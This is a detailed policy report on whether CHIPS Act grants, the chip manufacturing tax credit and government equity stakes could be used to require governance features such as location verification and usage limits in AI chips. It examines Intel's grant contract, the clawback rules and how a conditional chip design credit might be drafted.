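# CHIPS Act Awards and Government Equity Stakes as Leverage over Chip Governance Features

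## What are chip governance features, and who would have to build them?

The CHIPS and Science Act, which President Joe Biden signed on August 9, 2022, created grants, research funds and a tax credit to support computer chip manufacturing in the United States. Since August 2025 the government has also taken shares in some chip companies, beginning with about 10% of Intel. Over roughly the same years, some researchers and members of Congress have wanted AI chips to carry governance features. These are functions in a chip, its firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls it) or its packaging that let an outside party check or limit where the chip runs or how its owner uses it.

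Whether government money could buy these features depends a good deal on which company decides what goes into an AI chip, and that is usually not the company that owns the factory.

### What the features do

Location verification estimates where a chip is. Suppose a buyer declares that a chip will be in a data centre in southern Malaysia, and a trusted "landmark" server stands across the strait in Singapore. The server sends the chip a short message, and the chip sends back a reply signed with its own secret key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds puts the chip at most 150 × *t* kilometres away. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of Singapore, and no part of the Chinese mainland is that close. A reply from Beijing would take at least about 30 milliseconds. A smuggler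 can only slow the reply down. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the same method and mentions a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. According to research cited in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, covering the whole world this way would take fewer than five hundred landmarks.

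The method works only if the chip's key stays secret. Anyone who can extract the key can leave a computer in Malaysia to answer the pings and move the chip elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says it is unclear whether current chips could withstand a physical attack of that kind.

In remote attestation, a chip uses the same sort of key to sign a statement that proves its identity and the software it is running to someone elsewhere. A hospital that rents AI chips in a distant data centre might want this proof before it sends any patient records. The chip computes a digital fingerprint of its firmware and signs it. The hospital then checks the signature against a certificate from the chip's designer, and the fingerprint against the designer's published list of fingerprints. If either check fails, the chip is a fake or someone has tampered with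 it. This is ordinary commercial technology. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that Google checks the chips in its own data centres in a similar way. Attestation appeals to export officials because it could show that a chip still runs the firmware containing the location check.

Usage limits go further, because they restrict what the owner can do. In the version CNAS calls offline licensing, a chip comes with a licence to perform a set number of operations. A meter counts them down, and at zero the chip slows or switches off until an authorised party issues a new licence. A smuggled chip would stop working when its licence ran out, because its holder could not renew it. Another version caps how many chips can exchange data at high speed, so a buyer could run ordinary programs on them but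 could not link thousands together to train a frontier model.

These ideas are at very different stages of development. Location checks and attestation exist in commercial form. Usage limits are mostly still proposals, although some of the components exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the H100 already has counters for the operations it performs, and describes a proposal for metering circuits of fewer than 40,000 transistors each, a tiny fraction of the 80 billion on a chip. It also reports that on-chip mechanisms have been rated as having "low technological readiness" and that functional prototypes are lacking.

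Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, has also objected most loudly to usage limits. Its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", the company said in a statement reported by Export Compliance Daily (2025). It argued that hackers would find them too. The worry has a precedent in the Clipper chip, which CNAS itself brings up. This National Security Agency device had a built-in back door for government officials and severe security flaws. The objection is much weaker against a location ping, which lets the landmark server work out how far away the chip could be but not what work it is doing.

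### Why governments want them

The immediate reason for chip governance features is smuggling. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but once a chip has left the country, neither the exporter nor the Commerce Department has a reliable way to know who holds it. CNAS describes a case in which a smuggler created a Malaysian shell company to buy 2,400 chips through a reseller. The company put the chips in a nearby data centre so that inspectors would see them in use, then sent them to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on December 3, 2026, that he believes computers with his company's chips are being smuggled into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

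Three days before that hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" companies outside the United States, which rent out AI chips, to use a tool named Fleet Intelligence that verifies the identity and location of their chips. The tool so far covers a little over 100,000 of the millions of chips Nvidia has sold. It also checks the chips' integrity cryptographically, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. An earlier article in The Decoder describes Nvidia's location software as optional for customers to install and says it times the delay in messages to Nvidia's own servers. This is a real governance feature already in use, but a fairly weak one, because a company that means to smuggle chips has good reason to leave the software off, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the chips stop working without it.

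Congress may go further with the Chip Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department a year to require some "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sold abroad. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 leaves the choice of mechanism to the department, and on-site audits would count as well as pings (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), carried by Senator Banks's office, reported that the bill would go into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, and negotiators were still working on it in mid-November. The act would operate through export rules and would apply to a chip whether or not its maker had received a subsidy.

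Better information could also make the export rules more selective. They now cover every shipment of chips above certain performance levels, including shipments to honest buyers. When the Commerce Department tightened the rules in October 2023, it asked for ideas on hardware that could limit the training of large AI models, and suggested that chips with such hardware might be exempt.

The other reason is to verify rules about AI itself. If several governments agreed that nobody should train a model above a certain size without giving notice, each would want proof that the others were complying. Inspectors can watch a data centre's power use or count its servers, but they have to infer from outside what the machines are doing. For that reason, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) rates on-chip mechanisms as the most transparent of the methods it reviews, but it also warns of "severe,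 unsolved hardware security challenges". The party with the motive to cheat would be a state that holds the chips and has plenty of money to spend on breaking their security. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes addressing this with a second processor that sits with the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure and checks or restricts its work.

Proposals of this kind tend to assume that governments can tell the industry what to include. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that countries producing advanced chips require location verification and networking limits on all of them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) is more explicit that metered licensing would probably need a regulation or a treaty. Subsidies and shareholdings could substitute for such a mandate, and their reach depends on how AI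 chips are made.

### From design to data centre

For example, Nvidia engineers in California design the H100's circuits and turn them into a detailed layout. Nvidia is fabless, meaning it owns no chip factory, so it sends the layout to TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs, and it prints the layout onto silicon wafers. A memory maker, initially SK Hynix of South Korea, produces stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to the processor. TSMC then packages the chip by mounting the processor and memory stacks side by side on a thin slab of silicon and sealing them into a single unit. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn put the units on boards, and server builders install them in machines that typically hold eight. A cloud company or AI developer buys and runs the machines.

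AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, works in much the same way. Intel is the exception, since it both designs chips and manufactures them.

| Step | Nvidia | AMD | Intel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | AMD | Intel |
| Foundry | TSMC | TSMC | Intel for most of its Xeon server processors; TSMC for the Gaudi 3 AI accelerator |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Mainly Samsung and Micron | Outside suppliers |
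| Packaging | Mostly TSMC | Mostly TSMC | Intel's own plants for most processors |
| Servers | Foxconn, Quanta, Dell, Supermicro and others | Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Supermicro and others | Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Supermicro and others |
| Data centres (examples) | Microsoft, CoreWeave | Oracle, Meta | IBM |

Intel has its own factories and a foundry business that seeks outside customers, but TSMC makes Gaudi 3, the AI accelerator Intel released in 2024. Intel's factories contribute to AI computing mostly by making the Xeon, a general-purpose processor that runs alongside the AI chips in many servers, including some of Nvidia's own.

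The chip's designer, at the first step, makes most of the decisions about governance features. The designer lays out the circuits that store the key and count the operations, and writes and signs the firmware. A chip that checks for this signature will not load firmware without it. Nvidia might not need to change the silicon to add location verification. According to AI Frontiers, its chips already have the communication hardware, so a firmware update would be enough, and a former Intel firmware engineer quoted there said the work would be modest.

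In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, publicly called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview he gave to MIT Technology Review. Foster concedes that they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Still, the company has since made a location tool compulsory for some of its customers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that tracking may be infeasible. Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters in 2025 that much of the technology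 was built into Nvidia's products.

A usage limit that could withstand a determined owner's attempts to bypass it would need new circuits and therefore a new chip design, which would again have to come from Nvidia or AMD. Factories and packagers help make some features, such as a tamper-resistant enclosure, but it is harder to say how much they could add to a customer's chip on their own.

### Where the CHIPS Act money goes

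The CHIPS and Science Act has a headline figure of $280 billion, much of it for general science. The National Governors Association's *CHIPS AND SCIENCE ACT* gives the amounts for the three streams that concern the chip industry. The first and largest is $39 billion over five years for manufacturing incentives, mainly grants to companies that build, expand or modernise chip plants in the United States. The second is $11 billion over the same period for research, development and workforce measures. The third is a manufacturing tax credit, which covered 25% of the cost of building and equipping a plant when the act passed and was estimated to cost the Treasury $24 billion. In 2025, Congress raised the rate to 35% for plants that enter service after that year.

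The grants have gone overwhelmingly to owners of factories. In early 2024, the Commerce Department announced preliminary terms that offered Intel up to $8.5 billion, TSMC up to $6.6 billion for three plants in Arizona, Samsung up to $6.4 billion for its sites in Texas, and GlobalFoundries, which makes older kinds of chips for cars and defence, about $1.5 billion. These amounts came to about $23 billion, well over half of the manufacturing money, though some of them changed in the final contracts. None of it was for Nvidia or AMD, which had no factories to build. Likewise, only a company that invests in a plant can claim the tax credit.

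Research money is more flexible, since a laboratory or a chip designer can take it without owning a plant. CNAS recommended that the National Semiconductor Technology Center, the main body the act set up for chip research, help to pay for work on governance features. But in August 2025 the Commerce Department took back the money meant for Natcast, the nonprofit that ran the centre. Under a smaller scheme more closely related to governance features, the department offered small businesses about $54 million in April 2024 for research on topics that included "novel assurance and provenance technologies", meaning ways to tell where a chip came from and whether it is genuine. Research funds can produce a prototype, but they do not oblige Nvidia to put it in a product.

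This mismatch is the central difficulty in using chip subsidies for governance, because a grant contract binds only the company that signs it. If the Commerce Department wanted location verification in Nvidia's chips and had only its contract with TSMC, TSMC would have to require the feature before accepting orders from Nvidia, one of its largest customers. Intel received a grant and designs its own chips, and the government has owned shares in it since 2025, but it sells only a small fraction of the world's AI accelerators.

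## What conditions came with CHIPS Act grants?

CHIPS Act grants can come with wide-ranging conditions. Intel's November 2024 contract with the Commerce Department has terms on where Intel may build factories, how many of its own shares it may buy, which machines it may install and what childcare discount its staff should get. A term on location verification would not be especially unusual among these, although none of the contract's published security terms governs what a finished chip does.

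### The statute and the 2023 funding notice

Congress set some conditions itself. To qualify for a grant, a company needed an offer of support from a state or local government, commitments to invest in its workers and the surrounding community, agreements with local colleges or training bodies, and a plan to keep the plant running without more federal money. Builders had to pay construction workers at least the prevailing local wage. The Commerce Department had to set start and finish dates for each major project and recover money if the company missed them. The statute also let the department consider whether an applicant was responsive to the needs of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, but did not make this a requirement.

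The Commerce Department had discretion over many of the other conditions. Intel's contract cites the statute as authority for an award "on such terms as the Secretary considers appropriate", although other law limits that discretion.

The department used that freedom in its funding notice of February 2023. Anyone seeking more than $150 million had to submit a plan for providing childcare to plant and construction workers, and had to agree to share with the government part of any returns well above its own projections. The department also asked applicants about their plans for share buybacks over the next five years, and favoured companies that promised to limit them. Congress had barred companies from spending grant money on buybacks, but not from using their own money.

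The childcare requirement is probably the most useful precedent here. The statute calls for "worker and community investment" without mentioning childcare. The department added that requirement, and companies that wanted the money accepted it.

### The guardrails

The strictest conditions concern China. The statute contains two "clawbacks", which let the government recover money already paid if a company breaks a condition. The Department of Commerce's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), usually called the guardrails rule, defines what triggers them.

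Under the expansion clawback, a recipient may not materially expand chip manufacturing in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea for ten years after its award. A new factory always counts as a material expansion. Adding physical space to an existing factory, such as a cleanroom or a production line, counts if it raises capacity by more than 5% over the ten years. So a recipient whose Chinese plant can process 100,000 wafers a year could add enough space to reach 105,000. Capacity gained from better equipment inside the existing cleanroom would not count towards the limit.

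The rule is looser for older "legacy" chips, which for processors means the 28-nanometre generation or earlier. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* from NIST, the standards institute that houses the CHIPS office, a company may expand an existing legacy plant by 10%. It may expand further, or build a new legacy plant, if at least 85% of the output by value goes into final products used in the host country.

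To meet the 85% test, a company has to know where its chips end up. Chipmakers objected that they sell to equipment manufacturers and distributors, and often cannot follow a chip to its final user. They asked the department to count the place of first shipment instead. The department refused, saying that the first buyer is often a middleman and that companies could develop the tracking they needed. A grant condition can therefore require a chipmaker to find out where its products go, but this one covers older chips made in China, and the company would meet it with sales records, without any change to the chips.

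The technology clawback bars a recipient from knowingly doing joint research with a "foreign entity of concern", or licensing technology to one, if the work relates to technology that raises national security concerns. The term includes any company headquartered in China. Each award's contract specifies how long the restriction lasts; for Intel, that is until five years after a project is complete. The department deliberately made the restriction broader than export controls, so it can cover work that an export licence would allow. If a recipient breaks this condition, the department must recover the whole award.

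Both clawbacks extend to some of the recipient's affiliates. The draft rule covered any affiliate linked by 50% voting ownership. Crowell & Moring's *Final Rule From Commerce on National Security Guardrails for CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), a law firm's summary, explains that the final version raised the threshold to 80% for the expansion clawback. For the technology clawback, the department kept the power to act if a company under common control did something the recipient was barred from doing. Neither clawback reaches a customer such as Nvidia, and the rule protects ordinary foundry business by letting a recipient give any customer the technical information it needs to design a chip for the recipient's factories.

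### How the department enforces a condition

A direct funding agreement is the contract that sets the amount, milestones and conditions of a grant. Intel's *Direct Funding Agreement* (2024) offered up to $3.94 billion for factories in Arizona, $1.86 billion for Oregon, $1.5 billion for Ohio and $500 million for New Mexico, plus $65 million for workforce training. These amounts make up the award of "up to $7.86 billion" that Intel (2024) announced.

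To be paid under this contract, Intel had to complete a milestone, then send invoices showing that it had already spent at least as much of its own money as it was claiming. It also had to certify that its earlier statements to the department were still true, and it had to be meeting the programme's requirements on the day of payment. The department would then approve the request and pay within 30 days. The department could therefore review all the conditions at each payment.

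Breaking a term is an "event of default", though for most of the security and workforce terms, Intel has 45 days to fix a breach before it counts as one. After a default, the department can demand a corrective plan, withhold payments or cancel the unpaid part of the award. It can also impose extra conditions until Intel fixes the problem. An ordinary amendment needs both parties' signatures, so the department could not add a requirement for location verification just by writing to Intel.

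Money that Intel has already received is harder to recover, because the contract gives the government an express right to take it back only for certain kinds of breach.

| Breach by Intel | Can the department stop further payments? | Can it demand back money already paid? |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden expansion or joint research | Yes | Yes, up to the full award |
| Finishing a factory late | Yes, for that project | Yes, in stages, but at most 20% if Intel should finish within a year of the deadline |
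| Abandoning a factory, obstructing audits or making false statements | Yes | Yes, all or part |
| Forbidden share buybacks | Yes, with no period to put things right | No express right |
| Failing to carry out security or workforce plans | Yes, after 45 days | No express right |

For the terms in the last two rows, the department could still sue for damages, start proceedings to bar Intel from federal contracts, or reject its future applications. It could also recover money if Intel had falsely certified compliance. But its main leverage for enforcing these terms is the money it has not yet paid Intel, which shrinks with every milestone.

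By August 2025, Intel had received $2.2 billion in grants, according to CRN's *Intel's US Equity Deal*, and Intel (2025) put the unpaid remainder at $5.7 billion. If Intel had neglected its plan against counterfeit chips that summer and left the problem for more than 45 days, the department could have frozen up to $5.7 billion. After the final payment, the department would have had no money left to freeze for the same breach, even though Intel had to keep the plan in force for five years after each factory was complete.

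The guardrails, by contrast, give the department more leverage as it pays out more of the grant. Before the first payment there was nothing to claw back, and after the last one the department could have demanded about $7.8 billion. Governance features would have to go into successive generations of chips, long after the government had finished paying for the factory. A condition that was only added to the list of security plans would lose most of its force by then. To prevent this, its drafters would have to make violating it a ground for clawback, as Congress did with expansion in China.

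Intel's total liability, including any clawback, cannot exceed the money it received, except for fraud and certain claims by third parties. Intel can usually settle the most serious breaches by repaying that money and giving up the rest of the award, as long as it did not commit the breach to get out of the contract. A company could therefore hand the money back if a governance feature would cost it more than the grant. If Intel disputed a default, most remedies would be on hold for up to 180 days, although the department could still enforce the guardrails, and could withhold payments if the default affected the company as a whole.

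### Childcare, profits and buybacks

The conditions that attracted most attention concerned childcare and staffing, not security. Intel agreed to work in good faith towards several childcare benefits by January 2025. These included a 15% discount on fees at partner providers and up to $100 a day for emergency childcare, limited to 15 days a year per child. Intel would also try out a $200 monthly payment for families of hourly staff, and work with its contractors on a monthly payment of $300 per child for construction apprentices. It set staffing targets of 3,000 people in Arizona, 1,500 in Ohio, 1,300 in New Mexico and 430 in Oregon, and promised reasonable efforts to have apprentices do 15% of the construction work everywhere except Ohio.

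Profit sharing, which the contract calls "upside sharing", applied to every site but Oregon. Three, six and nine years after a project broke even, Intel would compare the project's total cash flow with an agreed threshold and pay the government a percentage of any excess. The public copy leaves out the thresholds and percentages, but it shows that Intel would never have to pay more than 75% of that project's grant.

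For two years after the award, Intel could not pay dividends or, with minor exceptions, buy back shares. For the next three years it could do both within limits. Larger buybacks, for instance, required an investment-grade credit rating and more than $6 billion of research spending over the previous twelve months. Intel also committed to spending at least $35 billion on research and development in the United States from 2024 to 2028.

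Critics thought the programme attached too many conditions to its grants. In April 2023 the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein used the funding notice as an example of what he called "everything-bagel liberalism", the habit of giving a project so many worthy goals that it struggles to achieve the main one. He argued that each requirement might be reasonable, but together they would raise costs and slow construction in a country where chip factories were already more expensive to build than in Taiwan. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, had defended the childcare requirement as a way to staff the factories. The industry was short of workers, and she argued that it would not find enough unless it could recruit and keep more women.

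Intel's contract gives some support to each side. The workforce money came to less than 1% of the award, and most of the childcare terms were promises to try. Intel had already decided in 2024 to suspend its dividend, so the ban on dividends probably cost it little. Terms this small are unlikely to have decided whether Intel built a factory. The critics have a stronger case about delay, since Intel filed its first application in July 2023 and signed the contract sixteen months later. But the department also had to examine Intel's finances, review its building plans and agree on milestones for four sites, and the contract does not show how much of the delay the social conditions caused.

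### What the security terms cover

The contract has a group of terms on national security, and they are mostly about the factory.

Intel must have a cybersecurity plan that protects its data and production systems, and an operational security plan that controls visitors and vets staff. It may not knowingly install chipmaking machines from a foreign entity of concern. It must also join a government programme for sharing information about threats, such as the FBI's InfraGard.

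The supply-chain security terms require Intel to identify its direct suppliers, their locations and their owners. Intel must make reasonable efforts to audit these suppliers and to collect "security attestations", which are suppliers' statements about their own practices, not remote attestation by a chip. It must also try to get lists of components from the companies that supply its equipment. These are flow-down clauses, which oblige a funded company to impose requirements on its own suppliers or customers. The flow-down clauses in the security terms apply only to companies that sell to Intel.

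The government has already used one commercial term of a grant to a factory owner, Intel, to bind a separate chip design company, at least on paper. If Intel sold the business that designs its processors, it would have to make that business promise to buy at least 60% of its most advanced chip manufacturing from Intel's foundry. Intel could demand this promise because it would be the seller, but it has no such power over Nvidia, which can take its designs to TSMC.

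The term on counterfeit prevention comes closest to regulating the chip itself. Intel's plan must include "requirements to integrate security features into production processes" and controls that make it harder for others to clone, counterfeit or relabel its products. A natural way to do this would be to give every chip an identity that is hard to copy, which location verification also needs. But the term covers how Intel makes chips, and Intel chooses the methods, so it could comply with markings and inspections instead. The term does not require a chip to report its location or the software it runs, or to limit what its owner does.

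A condition on chip functions would also be awkward to check under this contract. Government auditors may visit the factories and examine records, but Intel may withhold trade secrets unrelated to the project and competitively sensitive information such as its manufacturing recipes.

The published security terms do not reserve factory capacity for the Defense Department either. Intel makes chips for defence and intelligence users under Secure Enclave, a separate CHIPS-funded programme worth $3.2 billion. The public copy of the terms omits several passages, including an entire term on foreign ownership and influence, so a private commitment on government access is possible. A private commitment to put governance features in commercial chips seems much less likely, because customers would eventually notice them.

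Intel's grant gives the government one indirect way to help enforce chip governance requirements set by other rules, though only for Intel's own products. Intel must comply with export control laws, and anything more than a minor, unintentional violation counts as a default. If Congress passed the Chip Security Act and the Commerce Department then required location verification on exported AI chips, ignoring that requirement would put Intel's unpaid grant money at risk, in addition to the usual penalties.

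### The changes of 2025

In a speech to Congress in March 2025, President Donald Trump called the CHIPS Act a "horrible, horrible thing." On March 31, he signed an executive order that put the CHIPS office inside a new Investment Accelerator at the Commerce Department and required the accelerator to negotiate much better deals than the previous administration had. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that some of the earlier awards had seemed overly generous and that his department was renegotiating them. The department could not rewrite a signed contract on its own, but it still held most of the money, so companies waiting for payments had a good reason to renegotiate.

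In July the White House published its AI Action Plan, which made two recommendations that bear on governance features. The section on chip manufacturing recommended that the CHIPS office keep "removing all extraneous policy requirements" from the projects it funds. The section on enforcing export controls recommended that the Commerce Department and two White House offices work with industry and "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" on advanced AI chips to keep the chips out of countries of concern.

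The plan did not connect the two recommendations, although the Commerce Department had a leading role in both. The administration was probably interested in location verification as an export control tool and wanted fewer conditions on grants. The first recommendation is about getting factories built, and a location check does nothing for that. An official could still argue that a location check is not extraneous in the way that a childcare discount might be, because it protects national security, which was one of the CHIPS Act's main purposes. A month after the plan, the department gave up most of its remaining control over Intel's grant. As part of the share deal, it agreed to pay out the last $5.7 billion early and released the company from many of its conditions.

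## Can the chip manufacturing tax credit carry conditions?

The manufacturing tax credit can carry conditions, but only if Congress writes them into the tax code. Congress has already written one, which penalises companies for expanding chipmaking in China. The Commerce Department cannot add others, because companies claim the credit without signing a contract with the department. This seriously limits the department's leverage, since the credit is usually worth more than a grant.

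### How the credit works

The credit is in Section 48D of the tax code, and almost any taxpayer can claim it. The main exceptions are foreign entities of concern and companies that materially expanded their chipmaking in a country of concern during the same tax year.

The facility's primary purpose must be to make semiconductors or the machines that produce them. EY (2024), an accounting firm, explains that "primary" means more than 50%. The definitions in the IRS's final rule, *Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit Rules Under Sections 48D and 50* (2024), cover producing wafers, forming circuits on them and packaging the chips, which includes assembly and testing. A plant that only packages AI chips could therefore qualify.

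Within the facility, the credit covers tangible property that loses value over time and is integral to production. The company must have built the property or bought it new. Cleanrooms and chipmaking machines count. A wastewater plant some distance away can also count if the factory's owner owns it, connects it to the factory and uses it only for the factory. Land, offices, and the gases and chemicals used up in production do not count. The claimant does not have to own the factory. For example, a supplier that installs its own gas-handling system on the site may be able to claim the credit for that system.

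The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 raised the credit's rate from 25% to 35% for property that enters service after 2025. The IRS applies the rate to each piece of property separately, so a factory that opens in stages could earn both rates.

To collect the money, a company registers the investment with the IRS and calculates the credit on its tax return. It can choose to treat the credit as tax it has already paid, and if the credit is larger than its tax bill, the government pays the difference in cash. This option matters to a company like Intel, which lost almost $19 billion in 2024 and would have gained little that year from a credit that could only reduce its taxes.

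Suppose a company builds a $20 billion factory and $15 billion of the cost qualifies for the tax credit. In its 2023 funding notice, the Commerce Department told applicants to expect most grants to be between 5% and 15% of a project's capital cost, which would be $1 billion to $3 billion for this factory.

| Support for a $20 billion factory | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Credit at the old rate | 25% of $15 billion | $3.75 billion |
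| Credit at the new rate | 35% of $15 billion | $5.25 billion |
| Grant at the low end | 5% of $20 billion | $1 billion |
| Grant at the high end | 15% of $20 billion | $3 billion |

A company can take both a grant and the tax credit. TSMC's award of up to $6.6 billion was about 10% of the $65 billion it then planned to spend in Arizona. At that ratio, the factory in the example would get a $2 billion grant, well under half of its credit at the new rate.

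### The deadline at the end of 2026

The 2025 law raised the credit's rate but did not change the deadline, as Leddy noted in *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion*. Property qualifies only if its construction begins by December 31, 2026, but it can enter service later and still earn the 35% credit.

On November 19, 2026, Senators John Cornyn of Texas and Mark Kelly of Arizona, whose states have large Samsung and TSMC plants, introduced a bill to extend the deadline by five years. It went to the Senate Finance Committee, whose Republican chairman and senior Democrat had jointly called for an extension in August. The bill was still in committee on November 27, according to the South Korean news report *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력* (박, 2026). It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

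Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, wants the credit to run until 2032. A chip factory takes years to plan and build, so he thinks a long guarantee would attract more new investment than a higher rate for a short time. In *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) regards the credit as a subsidy for data centres and wants Congress to let it expire.

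The obvious time to add a condition would be when Congress extends the credit. Companies that start building this month will have met the existing terms, and a new requirement on those projects would change the deal after they had committed billions of dollars. Companies planning later factories will get the credit only if Congress extends it, so they have more reason to accept a condition.

### Why the Commerce Department cannot set terms

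With grants, the Commerce Department could choose among applicants and turn down a company that offered too little. It has no such choice with the credit, which is open to anyone who meets the statute's requirements. A chipmaker that refused to write a childcare plan might have lost its grant but could still have claimed the credit. The same would be true if it refused to support location verification.

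The Treasury Department, which writes the detailed rules with the IRS, has some discretion over definitions. It used this discretion to count growing silicon crystals as chipmaking and to include wafers for solar panels, citing supply chains and national security. But when companies asked it to cover office space inside factories, or existing buildings they bought and did not rebuild, it replied that this would be inconsistent with the statute. A rule about the functions of a finished chip would go much further than a definition of "manufacturing". The Commerce and Defense departments have a formal role in one decision, about which kinds of foreign expansion break the condition on China.

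That condition resembles the expansion clawback on grants and is also looser for legacy chips. A company that breaks it within ten years of putting the subsidised property into service must repay the whole credit through its taxes, a process called "recapture".

Suppose the factory in the example enters service in 2027 and earns its owner a $5.25 billion tax credit. If the owner builds an advanced chip factory in China in 2035, its tax bill for that year rises by $5.25 billion, unless it abandons the project within 45 days of a notice from the Treasury. The full credit stays at risk for ten years under this rule. Under the ordinary recapture rules, which apply when a company sells the property early, the amount at risk falls by a fifth of the credit each year and reaches zero after five years.

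The rule is good evidence that Congress can attach a lasting condition to a tax credit, even a condition on a company's conduct in another country. It also avoids the main weakness of the security terms in Intel's grant, which lost force as the government paid out the money. But officials can detect a new factory in China much more easily than they could verify that a chip reports its location reliably.

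### Why chip design does not qualify

A chip designer spends most of its money on engineers' wages, software and computing time. Section 48D covers tangible property in a factory, so it excludes these expenses and the offices where the engineers work. Intel, for example, can claim the credit for its factories but not for the wages of its processor designers. A fabless company could qualify only by investing in manufacturing, such as by buying machines for a partner's American plant, and the credit would cover only that investment.

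Design companies can use the general research credit, which is open to every industry but usually repays a much smaller share of spending. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) asked Congress to add chip design to Section 48D as well. It repeated the request in a May 2026 letter with 17 other business groups (Semiconductor Industry Association, *Top Business Groups Urge Congress to Extend, Expand Successful Semiconductor Tax Credit*, 2026). Leddy reports that SEMI, another industry association, lobbied for the same change in July and pointed to research credits in South Korea and Taiwan.

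The main proposal before the U.S. Congress is the *STAR Act of 2025*, a bipartisan House bill introduced that January. It would repay 25% of what a company spends designing chips in the United States, including wages, supplies, rented computing time and outside contractors. The design credit would run until the end of 2036, and factories would get the same new deadline. A company could not claim the research credit on the same spending. The bill predates the 2025 tax law and sets the rate for factories at 25%, so its sponsors would need to update it to avoid cutting the current rate.

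The bill has no condition about governance features. It would pay for work on them, because it covers design for any "new or improved function" and allows firmware work to continue after a chip goes into production. But it would pay equally for a designer's other work. A company that spent $20 million of its $2 billion annual US design budget on location verification would receive $5 million towards the feature. It would receive the same amount if it spent the $20 million on a faster memory controller instead.

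In June 2026 the bill was still with the House Ways and Means Committee, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025) listed no amendments. Other bills would widen the credit. The SEMI Investment Act would add suppliers of chipmaking materials, and the Semiconductor Superiority Act would confirm that factories in space can qualify. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI asked the White House in October 2025 to extend the 35% credit to AI data centres and server makers. That would bring in companies that buy AI chips, and Congress could then ask them to keep location checks switched on.

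### What a conditional design credit would need

A chip design tax credit conditioned on a governance feature is one possible way to reach Nvidia and AMD, but it would need a lot of text that the STAR Act lacks.

A condition on the credit would need to identify the chips that must have the feature, probably by computing performance, as the export rules do. Otherwise a company that designs chips for washing machines would have to add location verification to them. The condition would also need to define the feature by what it achieves. If the text just required "location verification", a designer could offer software that customers could choose not to install. A stricter version might require every covered chip to leave the factory with the check switched on, to sign its replies with a key that withstands specified attacks, and to reject firmware that removes the check.

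Drafters would also have to decide how much of the credit depends on the feature. By leaving the feature out, the designer in the earlier example would risk $5 million if the condition covered only the credit on the feature's costs, or $500 million a year if it covered the credit on all the company's design spending. The broader condition would give Congress far more leverage, but also give the designer more reason to fight the bill.

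Engineers may work on a chip for years before anyone can test it. Congress could delay the credit until the chip passes, but that would be hard on start-ups that need the cash. Or it could pay the credit as the company spends and recapture the money if the company later sells covered chips without the feature. The existing recapture rule would not do this, because it runs for ten years from when factory property enters service and is triggered by an expansion of manufacturing capacity. A company with no factories could take the design credit and never come within the rule. A new rule could keep the ten-year period and use sales of non-compliant chips as the trigger.

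Someone would then have to certify that the feature works. Companies normally claim a tax credit first and defend it later if the IRS objects, which can be well after they have spent the money. Senators recently asked Meta to explain why it claims the research credit on AI data centres, and Meta replied that the facilities require real experimentation (Gioino (2026), *An $8 billion Treasury break helped bring Meta’s tax rate to 2%*). If the government checked an AI chip's feature only after the credit was claimed, thousands of units could already be abroad.

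Congress has required certification before payment for other tax credits. The National Park Service certifies the restoration of historic buildings for a credit that the IRS administers. Section 48C, a credit for energy manufacturing, covers only projects that the Treasury Secretary has certified, up to an amount the Secretary designates, according to the text on GovInfo. NIST would be the natural certifier for chips, as it already runs a programme in which accredited laboratories test encryption products against a published standard. A laboratory could measure how quickly a chip replies to a landmark server, try to extract the chip's key and try to load firmware without the location check. The certificate would have to cover particular firmware versions as well as the chip, because an update could remove a feature that had passed.

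The drafting would determine how much power this gave the Commerce Department, which includes NIST. If NIST had to certify every chip that passed a published test, the credit would remain open to all who qualified. If officials could choose among applicants and cap the amounts, as under Section 48C, they would regain some of the bargaining power they have with grants, but the delays that come with grants would also return.

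The text would also need to cover certified chips that turn out to be insecure. If a researcher extracted the key from a chip two years after it went on sale, full recapture would punish a designer that had acted in good faith, and might discourage it from reporting the flaw. Giving the designer time to fix the flaw would be fairer, but the 45 days in the China rule would be too short. That is enough time to halt a building project, but correcting a flaw in the silicon with a new version of the chip could take a year or more.

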